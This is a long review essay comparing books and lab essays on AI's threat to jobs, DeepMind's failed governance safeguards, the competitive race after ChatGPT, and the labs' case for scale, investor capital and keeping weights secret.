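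Jacobin's *The Bosses’ Oldest Dream* (2026), adapted from *Obsolete*, describes why employers want to automate work. Charles Babbage, who designed mechanical computers in the nineteenth century, also wanted to watch workers closely and divide their jobs into measurable tasks, which he saw as a step towards automating the work. Lovely draws on the AI scholar Meredith Whittaker, who traces such methods to slave plantations. He also quotes the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who told him that chief executives around the world will automate jobs as fast as they can, and cites a 2025 World Economic Forum survey in which more than 40 percent of large employers planned to cut staff through automation by 2030. The Forum's headline for that report was 78 million new job opportunities by 2030, so the survey is better evidence of what employers want than of how many jobs will be left.

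Lovely then has to show that the project could succeed. In *Why Deep Learning Hasn't Hit a Wall*, a passage he cut from the book, Lovely (2026) counts three times the press announced that progress had stalled: in 2022, in late 2024 and after OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025. He says each method does run out, but researchers have usually found another by then. When simply making models bigger began to give smaller returns in 2024, the labs turned to models that work through a problem in steps before answering, and to training that rewards a correct proof or a repaired bug. He accepts that this cannot go on forever, but argues that nobody knows when progress will stop and that critics should not plan as if they did.

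Lovely calls the project an "inequality engine". In his account, people whose work was no longer worth paying for would have only the wealth they already owned, as in a worldwide game of musical chairs. He reports that investors value OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at $140 million to $167 million per employee, compared with $3.5 million to $30 million for the most valuable companies of recent decades. But valuations reflect what investors expect, and Doctorow would cite the same numbers as proof of a bubble.

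Even a perfectly obedient machine would put people out of work if its owner told it to. In *“Sam Altman Would Hate It.” My Book Obsolete is Available for Preorder*, Lovely adds two problems to the usual ones of getting AI to do what people want and of wanting the right things: companies will make their systems only as safe as competition rewards, and governments will race to develop AI because they fear foreign rivals.

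So Lovely wants to stop the project. He says he first looked for milder proposals that would not make him seem naive, then decided that trying to be taken seriously was keeping him from being serious. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter that Lovely welcomed, though he said in *We Should Stop, Not Slow, Our Obsolescence* that it did not go far enough. He would not give up the technology altogether. He thinks deep learning, the method behind today's models, is "incredible" but that the wrong people are using it for the wrong things. His precedent is the Nuclear Freeze movement of the 1980s, which he credits with turning Ronald Reagan towards arms control.

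### What the systems could do by the end of 2026

One way to judge between the two books is to check whether the systems do what the companies claim, and the evidence of 2026 on this strongly favours Lovely's *Obsolete*. The labs' open talk of replacing workers does not settle the question. Christopher Webb takes it as candour in *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?*, his Jacobin review of *Obsolete*, while Bender and Hanna take it as advertising. The enormous spending does not settle it either, because Doctorow can explain it without anyone believing in the product.

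On 8 September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. About 10,000 AI agents took 88 hours to prove that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid (Live Science, *"Why would you ruin your career?"*, September 2026). In November the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, relying heavily on AI, proved that this can happen with no outside force (Terence Tao, *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity*, November 2026). AI also helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis that month.

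These results rule out two of the sceptics' usual explanations. A model can't have memorised a proof that nobody had written. Fluency alone also can't explain a proof that passes a computer check, as OpenAI's did, because the checking program rejects any step that does not follow. The theorem is true whether or not the model "understood" the proof.

They also weaken Bender's claim that the breadth of AI is an illusion. Chess programs and protein programs are separate, but in October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by a single model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems, according to *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (Retraction Watch, October 2026). *New Math from OpenAI* (Zvi Mowshowitz, October 2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with one prompt each. The model made no progress on most of them,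 and three papers had a sign error, but nobody built a separate system for each problem.

Results in mathematics can make AI look more capable than it is, though, because a computer can check the answers, which it can't do for most paid work. The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025) tests AI agents on projects that clients paid freelancers to do, and measures how often the result is at least as good as the professional's. The best agent scored 2.5 percent in October 2025. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reports a score of 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2.

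A product that matches a professional on two projects in five is not a con, but it fails on the other three, and a client may not know in advance which those will be. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Epoch AI, November 2026) tested six recent models on tasks from Epoch's own research work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. The models relied on first attempts, had trouble picking out the main findings and preferred their own output to better human work. Someone still has to find and fix these faults, and Bender and Hanna say employers pile this kind of checking onto their staff.

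### What has happened to jobs

US employment totals do not show the job losses that should appear if AI were already replacing workers on the scale Lovely fears. Unemployment was 4.0 percent in November 2026, although hiring had stalled and payrolls fell by 6,000, according to *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (HRD America, December 2026).

*Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Fortune, December 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month in a country where employers normally lay off more than a million people a month. The true number could be lower, because executives would rather cite AI than admit to weak sales. It could also be higher, because the count misses companies that quietly stop hiring. Goldman also estimates that data centre construction employs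 319,000 more people than the earlier trend would suggest, but a laid-off copywriter may not have the skills for that work.

Young workers may be the first affected by a hiring freeze. Jacobin cites Stanford economists who found in payroll data that employment among people aged 22 to 25 fell 16 percent in just over a year in the fields most exposed to AI. This is Lovely's best labour-market evidence, but the drop could have other causes, such as technology companies correcting for overhiring after the pandemic.

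Call centres ought to be an easy target, because chatbots do something close to the same job. Revelio Labs (October 2026), in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, puts employment 5.3 percent below its peak of December 2023. In the middle-income countries it studied, half of those who moved on found other customer service, sales or office work, usually for less pay. Lovely can point to the end of a long expansion, and Bender and Hanna to people who still have jobs but worse ones. The decline isn't universal, either. The Philippine industry association says its contact centre and business process firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025, according to The Straits Times (November 2026), in *AI was supposed to kill this industry. So why is it still growing?*

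Programming shows why capable systems have not yet displaced more people. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (July 2026), He and colleagues followed 802 developers whose employer had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of code changes per developer did double, and the share that the company later reversed did not rise. But code is only an ingredient. The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent and software releases by only 30 percent, while downloads did not keep pace, as MIT Sloan (September 2026) reported in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*

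A gap of that size can arise when AI speeds up only part of the work. Suppose coding takes 36 percent of the time needed for a release, and AI makes it 2.8 times as fast. Coding then takes about 13 percent of the original time and the other work still takes 64 percent, so the team can finish about 30 percent more releases. Even if coding took no time, output would rise by only about 56 percent. Deciding what to build, testing it and agreeing to ship it would take as long as before, and the people who do this work would become more valuable. The collapse in wages that Lovely describes would happen only if machines took over these tasks too.

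### What survives of *The AI Con*

Bender and Hanna's term for the technology, "conversation simulator", no longer fits something that can prove theorems and complete two in five freelance projects. Their view of the doomers as salesmen also looks weaker. Some executives no doubt enjoy hearing that their product is powerful enough to end the world, but that doesn't explain why employees would ask their companies for restraint that could lower the value of their own shares.

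They also say that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. Lovely told McKenzie about research in which people who read arguments about existential risk became more worried about it but no less worried about immediate harms. He says news coverage of bias in AI has grown since ChatGPT appeared, although coverage of existential risk has grown faster. But Congress has limited time, so proposals for laws on existential risk and on present harms can still compete for its attention.

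But their questions about who benefits and who decides apply even when the systems work well. Software that scores a delivery driver accurately gives the employer more control than software that makes mistakes, because the driver has fewer grounds for appeal. Even the Navier–Stokes proof raised the question of who should benefit. Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Alpöge, and OpenAI denies having seen that work.

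Bender and Hanna's advice to ask what a particular system does, and how it was tested, also holds up. A model can be brilliant at mathematics and unreliable at much simpler tasks. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (NPR, November 2026) reported a test in which 14 percent of seven chatbots' October answers about voting logistics were wrong or out of date. An election office would be right to refuse such a system, however good it was at mathematics. Refusal will be harder to defend when a system does the job well, because Bender and Hanna could no longer point to its mistakes and would have to argue that someone needs the wages.

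### What Lovely has yet to show

Lovely can fairly reply that the job losses may simply be late. Only a quarter of American businesses use AI, according to the Census Bureau figures in Fortune's report, and the models that score well on freelance work are very new. In mid-2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within one to five years. The prediction has until 2030 to come true, so supporters can keep saying "not yet" until then.

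The bigger gap is between doing many tasks and producing labour in general. McKenzie, who is much more impressed by the technology than Bender and Hanna, told Lovely that he did not quite accept that it produces labour. He said that a user turns a crank and "cognition comes out". Nurses and electricians do a lot of thinking, but they also have to be physically present. The freelance index leaves out physical work and covers separate projects, so even a perfect score would not show that a machine could do most jobs.

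The remedy also needs more support. The Nuclear Freeze helped to change the political mood, but neither superpower adopted the freeze. Reagan's change of course led to a treaty that abolished one class of missiles and left thousands of other warheads in place. He also had one main rival to negotiate with, and the missiles were not a consumer product. Lovely's remedy would require several companies in at least two countries to stop improving a product that hundreds of millions of people already use. Lovely is right that a campaign that waits for mass unemployment may start too late, but one that starts now will have to win over voters who, so far, mostly still have jobs.

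## Safeguards that gave way to competition: Supremacy and The Infinity Machine

Lovely wants the public to restrain the AI companies. Parmy Olson's *Supremacy* and Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine* describe how some founders tried to do this from inside the companies, and how few of their safeguards lasted. Neither book relies on anything like Hao's theory of empire. In both accounts, people who feared what one company might do with very powerful AI found that only a few very rich companies could pay for it, and then that their rivals would not wait.

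### Olson's two founders

Olson argued on the podcast Keen On America in November 2024 that Demis Hassabis and Sam Altman both began with large humanitarian aims. Hassabis hoped that AGI would cure cancer and solve climate change, and Altman wanted it to make everyone richer. They ran their companies very differently. Hassabis told his engineers that he would measure success by two or three Nobel Prizes within ten years, and he gave most of his time to scientists with PhDs. Altman preferred engineers and former start-up founders, and spent about a third of his day on recruitment.

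Altman and Hassabis ended up in much the same position because neither could pay for the computers and researchers he needed. DeepMind sold itself to Google, and OpenAI took money from Microsoft. Olson says both labs became "de facto product arms" of the larger companies, and she blames the "force of gravity" around big technology firms rather than bad intentions. If she is right, replacing either man with someone with better intentions would not have changed much.

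The labs did have bargaining power. The net.wars review of *Supremacy* highlights Olson's report that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, was furious that his 5,000 AI employees lagged behind fewer than 200 people at OpenAI. DeepMind's scientists were just as hard to replace, and its founders spent seven years using this to demand limits on Google's control.

### The ethics board of 2014

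By 2013 Facebook, Google and Microsoft were offering DeepMind's researchers two or three times what it could pay them. According to Olson, Facebook then offered $800 million for the company. The founders wanted an ethics board, with some independent members, that would have legal control of AGI once DeepMind had built it. Mark Zuckerberg refused, but Google agreed to the board and bought DeepMind in January 2014 for $650 million, or $600 million in other reports.

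The founders thus accepted at least $150 million less from Google, which had promised them a board. According to a *Book review* on the forum LessWrong, Mallaby writes that Hassabis also turned Zuckerberg down because Zuckerberg could not see that AI mattered more than virtual reality or 3D printing. In Mallaby's account, Hassabis chose Google largely because it could supply enough compute.

Accounts differ on what happened to the board. Hodson's *DeepMind and Google*, a 2019 article in The Economist's magazine 1843, revealed a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, drawn up by senior London barristers before the sale. It gave an Ethics Board control of DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever that might exist. One source told Hodson that the agreement had solid legal force, and another that all three founders sat on the board. Olson says the board "never actually happened".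 Mallaby describes at least one meeting of a DeepMind safety board, at Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX. Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman heard DeepMind's plans there and later backed OpenAI, and Hassabis felt they had double-crossed him.

These versions are compatible if the contract was real and the board met but never did any regular work. Even a working board would have had little to do under the terms Hodson describes, because its power applied only to AGI. Google could keep using everything DeepMind built before AGI, and the two sides could argue for years about whether a given system counted as AGI. Musk was also a poor choice for a disinterested overseer, because he had just tried to buy DeepMind himself.

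The founders may not have had to sell DeepMind. Hodson writes that the company had plenty of cash and a plan to pay for research by designing games. Digitopoly's *Book review* considers any path but a sale hard to imagine, given how little money British investors would risk. DeepMind's later accounts support the review. The company lost £282 million in 2017, even after charging other companies in Google's group £54 million for its services. The failure of Hassabis's own games studio in 2005 also supports it. OpenAI and Anthropic later raised large sums without selling themselves outright, but, as Olson points out, OpenAI got much of its money from Microsoft.

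### The health panel, 2016 to 2018

DeepMind's most open experiment in oversight concerned hospital records. In February 2016 it founded DeepMind Health, led by its cofounder Mustafa Suleyman. The new division developed Streams, an app that alerts doctors and nurses when a patient may have a dangerous kidney injury. The work required patient data from the National Health Service (NHS), so DeepMind appointed nine people from medicine, technology and public life to an Independent Review Panel. DeepMind (2017) said it had picked people "who could be angry and critical".

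The panel's terms were generous by corporate standards. According to the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018), members did not sign non-disclosure agreements and could commission outside experts at DeepMind's expense. DeepMind required only that they publish a report every year. The panel ordered a security audit and a legal opinion, and it urged DeepMind to publish its later hospital contracts, which DeepMind did. Britain's Information Commissioner separately ruled in July 2017 that the Royal Free hospital trust had broken data protection law when it gave DeepMind patient details for testing Streams.

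However, the panel had no power to stop anything. Hodson reports that one member, Mike Bracken, resigned in December 2017 because he thought the panel was closer to window-dressing than real oversight. Bracken had asked Suleyman to give members the powers of non-executive directors, who can vote on a company's decisions, and Suleyman scoffed. DeepMind said it had "no recollection" of this. The panel's chairman, Julian Huppert, replied that the arrangement was more radical than Bracken allowed, because members could speak publicly, whereas company directors must keep confidences. Members did have that freedom, but it restrains a company only if the company minds embarrassment. DeepMind also kept the final say over who joined the panel.

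In its second report, published in June 2018, the panel asked what would happen if Alphabet, the parent company of Google and DeepMind, told DeepMind Health to break a promise. It recommended finding a way to keep public commitments in force despite a change of leadership or a decision by the owners.

Five months later, Google took over DeepMind's health team. On 13 November, Hassabis, Suleyman and King (2018) called the move "a major milestone" in *Scaling Streams with Google*. The partner hospitals had three days' notice, according to records that Hodson cites. Research Professional News reported that the panel closed as well. DeepMind said the panel was too focused on Britain to suit an international business, according to Silicon UK's *Google To Take Over Controversial NHS App*.

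Suleyman had written in 2016 that patient data would never "be linked or associated with Google accounts, products or services", but Streams was now going to become a Google product. DeepMind answered that contracts would move only with the hospitals' consent and that Google could not use the records for its other services. None of these accounts shows that Google misused the records. But the people DeepMind had chosen to check on such promises lost their role when the promises were most in doubt.

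### The talks on independence, 2015 to 2021

Meanwhile the founders were negotiating for much greater independence from Google. When Google reorganised itself under Alphabet, it told them DeepMind could become a separate company in the group, as the self-driving car unit Waymo did. Olson says they spent years with lawyers designing a new kind of company whose board would keep AGI out of any one corporation's control. They approached people such as Barack Obama and Al Gore about joining the board, and flew the whole staff to Scotland to announce the plan.

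Olson also found that Google had signed a term sheet promising the new organisation $15 billion over ten years, an average of $1.5 billion a year, or about four times DeepMind's 2017 loss. But a term sheet usually records what the parties intend without obliging them to complete the deal, and Google did not complete it. In late April 2021 Hassabis told staff on a video call that the talks were over. *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent*, Slashdot's extract from the Wall Street Journal's report, adds that a new ethics board, made up mostly of senior Google executives, would review DeepMind's work. In 2014 the founders had asked for a board with independent members and legal control.

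Olson's explanation is partly that Hassabis lost his protector when Larry Page gave up running Google. Page, a Google cofounder, shared Hassabis's interest in AGI and trusted him to work alone. In 2019, Hodson had listed DeepMind's other means of influence, chiefly the loyalty of its scientists and the good publicity it brought Google. Google might have regretted losing either, but neither gave DeepMind a legal right to leave. The founders could have threatened to resign, but they had money at stake. A source told Hodson that Alphabet had delayed by two years the date when they could leave with their full proceeds from the sale.

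Competition with other labs explains little of this. The health panel closed four years before ChatGPT appeared, and the talks failed eighteen months before it. In both cases Google used its ordinary rights as owner, which DeepMind had given up in 2014 because it needed capital. The evidence therefore supports Olson's "gravity" better than the claim that a race destroyed these safeguards.

### A false rumour and a rushed release

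The race matters more from November 2022. Google's researchers had invented the transformer, the design ChatGPT is built on, and had built chatbots, but Google didn't release them. According to Olson, the company feared that a chatbot might say something vile under Google's name, and that people might use it instead of the search engine, whose advertising supplied most of the company's revenue. Self-interest therefore explains a good deal of Google's caution. OpenAI's staff were terrified that Google would release a chatbot first, and one told Olson it was like "playing with Google's toys".

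OpenAI had considered launching a chat assistant alongside its next model, GPT-4, in March 2023. Inside Retail reports that in mid-November 2022 rumours about a project at Anthropic "galvanized" Altman, who ordered a chatbot as fast as possible. "We got to ship this in two weeks," one person recalled. ChatGPT came out on 30 November. According to Mallaby, the rumours were false because Anthropic, which had a similar product, was not about to release it.

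The rumour was probably not the only cause. In an interview summarised by OODA Loop, Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, recalled that the executives spent a whole meeting on whether to release the tool at all, and that Altman argued for "just trying it". An executive speaking on the record has reason to describe careful debate rather than panic, but both can be true. Altman may have wanted to release it anyway and hurried because of Anthropic.

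Hardly anyone at OpenAI expected much from ChatGPT's launch. Willison (2023) quotes a report that many employees, including some in safety roles, did not notice it. Others bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000, but it had a million users within five days.

"Once ChatGPT had been embraced by consumers, the incentives for gradualism crumbled," Mallaby writes. Nobody at Google had been able to say how much the company was losing by being cautious, but now executives could watch a competitor gain the users they had declined to serve. In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group, to "significantly accelerate" progress (Alba and Love, 2023, *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research*). Hassabis, who two years earlier had been trying to get his lab out of Google, was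 now leading its response to OpenAI and Microsoft. At about the time of the merger, he told Mallaby that this was "wartime" and that the two companies had "parked the tanks on the lawn".

### Why two careful firms might both rush

A simple game with invented numbers shows how this can happen even when both firms would rather be careful. Suppose two labs have each built a chatbot and can either test it for six months or release it now. The market is worth 10. If they release at the same time, each gets 5, but if only one rushes, it gets 8 and the other gets 2. Each rushed release also leads to accidents and public distrust, which reduce each lab's payoff by 2, whichever lab was to blame.

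| | B waits | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | A gets 5, B gets 5 | A gets 0, B gets 6 |
| **A rushes** | A gets 6, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B waits, A gets 6 by rushing and 5 by waiting. If B rushes, A gets 1 by rushing and nothing by waiting. So A does better by rushing either way, and so does B, but then each gets 1 when both could have had 5 by waiting. Good intentions don't help unless they are strong enough to make a lab accept less money. The table also leaves out the public, who could lose 50 from a rushed release without changing either lab's best choice.

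But this game does not quite fit the release of ChatGPT. In the table, A should rush whatever it believes about B, so a rumour would make no difference. OpenAI, however, apparently changed its schedule because of one. If rushing alone were worth only 4, because a half-tested product embarrasses the company that sells it, each lab would prefer to wait as long as the other did, and would rush only if it thought the other was more likely than not to rush. A false rumour could then start a race that neither lab wanted, and reliable information about the other's plans might prevent it.

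Governments can change the payoffs in either version. In the original table, a fine of 2 for releasing an untested model would cut the reward for rushing alone from 6 to 4, making waiting the better choice whatever the other lab did. This works only if a regulator can tell a tested model from an untested one and can fine every serious competitor, including foreign ones.

The labs could also make an agreement. Because they release models repeatedly rather than once, each could punish a rival that broke its word. Competition law makes such deals awkward, since rivals who agree to delay their products look much like a cartel. Mallaby tends to think the race was inevitable, and in one passage he, or perhaps Hassabis, blames rivalry with China for making restraint among American companies almost impossible. The LessWrong reviewer answers that countries more hostile to each other have reached agreements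 on nuclear weapons. The reviewer also notes that Mallaby himself traces the race to Altman and Musk, for reasons that had little to do with China.

The table also assumes a fixed number of players, but Hassabis's attempt to prevent a race by having only one lab helped to create a second. He had hoped to gather the best researchers into one team, on the model of the Manhattan Project, so that nobody would need to race. Musk helped to found OpenAI because he feared that Google would control AGI and, according to Mallaby, also because DeepMind had rejected his offer to buy it.

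Leaders also respond differently to the same incentives. Anthropic had a chatbot in 2022 and held it back, while Altman released OpenAI's. Hassabis has come to rely on such differences. According to The Wire, he concedes in the book that formal safeguards have given way to his own efforts to be present when decisions are made. The weakness of that plan is that Google decides whether he is included.

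### Whether the authors were too close

Both authors have been criticised for liking their subjects too much. The Wire's reviewers say Mallaby's admiration for Hassabis "sometimes tips into advocacy", and that he is less fair to Altman and to Suleyman, who disputes Mallaby's account of how he left DeepMind. Fortune (2026) reported that, after publication, Mallaby appeared on stage with Hassabis in London and called him "the most interesting figure in AI".

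The more serious charge, from The Wire's reviewers, is that Mallaby writes little about the writers and artists whose work trained the models, and almost nothing about the workers who shape the models' behaviour. Hassabis would have had little to say about those workers in thirty hours of conversation, and Hao found them by going elsewhere. Someone who read only Mallaby's book could conclude that the race mainly damaged the founders' ideals.

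Critics of *Supremacy* complained more about Olson's view of the technology. The Star's *A new book chronicles the battle over AI*, a reprinted Los Angeles Times review, praises her reporting but says she is too captivated by AI's potential and pays too little attention to its long history of hype. That objection is less convincing now than it was then. Olson told Keen that other readers had found her too kind to the founders, which surprised her because the last quarter of the book is "almost like a polemic". She is kind about the founders' motives but critical of the results, which seems fair because both men asked for safeguards and then stayed on when those safeguards failed.

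The best defence of both authors is their reporting. "Insider accounts with this much richness are rare," Digitopoly's reviewer writes of Mallaby. No outsider could have known about the $15 billion term sheet or the meeting at SpaceX. Mallaby was close to Hassabis but still reported, according to The Wire's summary, that Hassabis quietly forced out Suleyman under cover of a misconduct investigation. Olson, who broke the story of Suleyman's removal from his management role, says it came after allegations of bullying. The removal also deprived DeepMind of the founder who, according to the LessWrong review, had pressed Google hardest for an ethics and safety board.

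But this defence justifies talking to insiders more than it justifies befriending the boss. Hodson uncovered the Review Agreement by speaking to 25 people, most of them anonymously, even though Hassabis refused his repeated requests for an interview. Olson learned of the failed talks from people familiar with them. Hassabis himself mainly gave Mallaby evidence of his own state of mind, including the "wartime" remark. That evidence is valuable because it shows how quickly a man who had spent years asking for restraint came to think of his work as a war.

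## The companies' own case for size, speed and confidentiality

Hassabis, Altman and Dario Amodei have all warned that the technology they are building could do great harm. In several essays, most of them from 2026, Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and the leaders of OpenAI have explained why they continue. They argue that large models will bring benefits people should not have to wait for, and that somebody will build such models anyway. They also say that the work needs investors' money and that some of it has to stay secret.

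### Benefits worth hurrying for

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If he is right about AI, delay also kills people, because a cure that arrives a year late can't save those who died of the disease that year.

Sam Altman, who leads OpenAI, and Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, compare AI to electricity reaching a rural American town in the 1920s (*Built for broad benefit*, 2026). Families first got light in the evening, and the larger gains came later, as more people got power and found new uses for it. They want to give everyone on Earth a "personal AGI" that could explain a medical bill or help to start a business. That goal is a reason to build general models, since nobody can write a separate program for every question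 people might ask.

The comparison shows what they hope for, but it is not evidence that AI will deliver it. It also fits public provision at least as well as it fits OpenAI. Private companies saw little profit in running lines to American farms, so most farms got electricity only after the federal government began lending to rural cooperatives in the 1930s.

Better evidence would come from giving a large general model and a small specialised one the same medical problem, then comparing what each cost and which led to a treatment that worked in patients. Hao prefers small systems such as AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, which helped Hassabis win a Nobel Prize and is much smaller than a modern chatbot. But AlphaFold handles only one kind of problem, and it was trained on an archive of protein structures that biologists had spent decades building. The case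 for large models is strong in mathematics, where a single general model made progress on hundreds of different problems in 2026. Medicine is harder to speed up, because doctors still have to wait to see whether patients live longer.

### Why Anthropic's founders left OpenAI

Amodei trained as a biologist, moved into AI in 2014 and became OpenAI's vice-president of research, leading the work on GPT-3, the large language model released in 2020. He left that December, around the same time as his sister Daniela and several colleagues, and together they founded Anthropic in 2021. Fortune (2023) reported that many of those who left in 2021 had worked on AI safety and went because of "cultural and strategic shifts" at OpenAI. They had not turned against large models. Amodei and another founder, Jared Kaplan, had done as much as anyone to show that bigger models worked better.

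*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) explains Anthropic's original purpose. Amodei thought the risk from AI depended on how people built it, so a careful company could lower the risk across the whole industry. Other labs could copy its published safety methods, and they would have to match its good practices to compete for staff. When someone accepts a job at Anthropic because of a particular practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few people do this, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top".

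Anthropic also says it needs the most capable models for its research. A safety researcher there wrote in *The Checklist* that the company's safety work depends largely on "access to frontier technology". Amodei says studying 2023 models for the dangers he worries about now would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

The argument also assumes that powerful AI is coming whatever Anthropic does. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) calls humanity's passage through this period "inevitable", and he has repeatedly warned against letting authoritarian states build such systems first. OpenAI's leaders have a different reason for wanting several strong labs. In *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026), they say that competition gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power.

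### Whether a careful lab slows the race or speeds it up

Even if somebody will build powerful AI anyway, Anthropic could make matters worse by bringing the date forward. Amodei accepts that "being ahead also accelerates the field". His case therefore depends on whether the benefits of the good practices Anthropic spreads outweigh the harm of everyone having less time.

To show that Anthropic leads its rivals to adopt expensive safeguards, Amodei would need examples that they would not have adopted without it. His best recent candidate is the embedded evaluator, an outside specialist who works inside a lab with an employee's access. Anthropic committed to this in September 2026 without waiting for its competitors. Amodei says a White House accord has since recommended similar steps for the industry, but the recommendation places no burden on other labs until they let evaluators in.

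The false rumour that helped to hurry OpenAI into releasing ChatGPT is evidence against his theory. Anthropic was holding back its own chatbot, as a careful lab should under that theory, but it still sped up the race just by being a credible competitor.

Hao answers that each group that left OpenAI over safety soon needed the same money and chips as OpenAI. Anthropic announced its first $124 million from investors in May 2021. Five years later it raised $65 billion in a single round, more than 500 times as much. Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 to start Safe Superintelligence, which meant to sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence, and it raised $1 billion within months. This history shows that splitting off from a lab has been a poor way to reduce the demand for chips, though it doesn't show that the founders were insincere or that the world would be safer if they had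 stayed at OpenAI.

Some people who share Amodei's fears reject his strategy. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic pulls its rivals into two races, one towards better safety and one towards superintelligence. He thinks this is a bad trade because even the best current safety practices are "woefully inadequate". He adds that Anthropic could set an example from second place. Amodei concedes in a footnote that this would work to some extent, though less powerfully.

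Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, disagrees with Amodei about how much time safety needs. Amodei believes that an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the danger. If so, a leading lab can slow down for a while and still be ahead. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks it will take many years to make the risk very small, and that America's lead over China is much shorter than that. If he is right, America needs an agreement with China. He would pause research as soon as possible and then try to negotiate one.

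### The need for investors

Altman said in 2017 that OpenAI started as a nonprofit because "we don't ever want to be making decisions to benefit shareholders." The campaign group Not For Private Gain quotes this against him in *An Open Letter*, which opposes the company's restructuring. The company's defence is that donors could not pay for the computers, so it needed investors, who want a return. By 2023 it had accepted terms from Microsoft that one journalist, quoted by Fortune, compared to lending the company to Microsoft until OpenAI had earned enough to repay it.

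Not For Private Gain replies that building AGI was never the charity's purpose. OpenAI's founding documents commit it to making sure AGI benefits humanity, and its president, Greg Brockman, once said that "our goal isn't to be the ones to build it". A charity with that purpose could have done safety research or argued for regulation on a much smaller budget. OpenAI needs the capital only if it has to build the largest models itself, so the argument for raising capital depends on the argument for staying at the frontier.

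*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) examines the company's October 2026 application to list its shares. Anthropic had promised to spend roughly $800 billion on compute, more than twice what the Apollo programme cost in today's money. It's hard to imagine donors paying that. But Anthropic wants the capital in order to grow, rather than to stay in business. The filing shows that it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion, and that more cash came in than went out in the first half of the year.

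### What the stock-market listing changes

The November listing raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The banks then exercised their option to buy more shares, and Anthropic (2026) gave the final total as 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, or about $93.5 billion. The proceeds and the cash Anthropic already had would cover a little over a quarter of its compute commitments. Customers or further investors will have to supply the rest, so a long slowdown would leave Anthropic paying for computers it ordered because it expected rapid growth.

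Outside shareholders can't simply order Anthropic to hurry. It is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that lets directors weigh a public purpose against profit, and a special class of share will keep its founders largely in charge. The founders and employees together can also overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic created to protect its mission. The people who shield the company from impatient investors therefore own a great deal of its stock themselves.

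The filing is also in tension with Amodei's essays. In September he wrote that recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, "must be pursued very carefully, if at all". According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic makes it the core of its business plan in the filing and says it will lose to its rivals without it. Anthropic could keep to both statements by automating its research under close human supervision, but it has told investors that its business depends on something its chief executive says it might have to give up.

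Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the filing contains little about the risks to everyone else. Securities law requires companies to warn investors, so the word count is weak evidence of what Anthropic cares about. His proposal for a second prospectus, written for the public, is more useful than his complaint.

### Keeping weights and methods private

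Anyone with a copy of a model's parameters, or weights, can run the model. While a lab keeps the weights on its own servers, it can refuse dangerous requests, watch for misuse and ban users. Once it publishes them, a criminal can retrain the model to answer dangerous requests, and the lab can't take the copies back. Amodei's main examples of misuse are cyberattacks and biological weapons.

OpenAI expects secrecy to work only for a time. It says that dangerous capabilities will not stay inside a few labs, and that models open to everyone will increasingly approach today's best. Brockman describes a "defenders window", a limited period when the people who protect computer systems can use the strongest models before attackers have anything as good. To support this argument, the labs would need to show that publishing their weights would let attackers do things they can't already do with open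 models, and that defenders are using the time to fix weaknesses.

The danger of publishing weights doesn't justify every secret. A list of the books in the training data, or the wages of the people who labelled it, would do little to help someone plan an attack. Training methods are a harder case, because publishing a way to train models more cheaply would help careless developers as well as honest competitors.

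Anthropic relied on that concern in autumn 2026, when it let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, study how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a good reason if a faster race is dangerous, but a company that only wanted to protect its lead could give the same reason. METR did at least see the evidence and could tell readers that much of it was missing.

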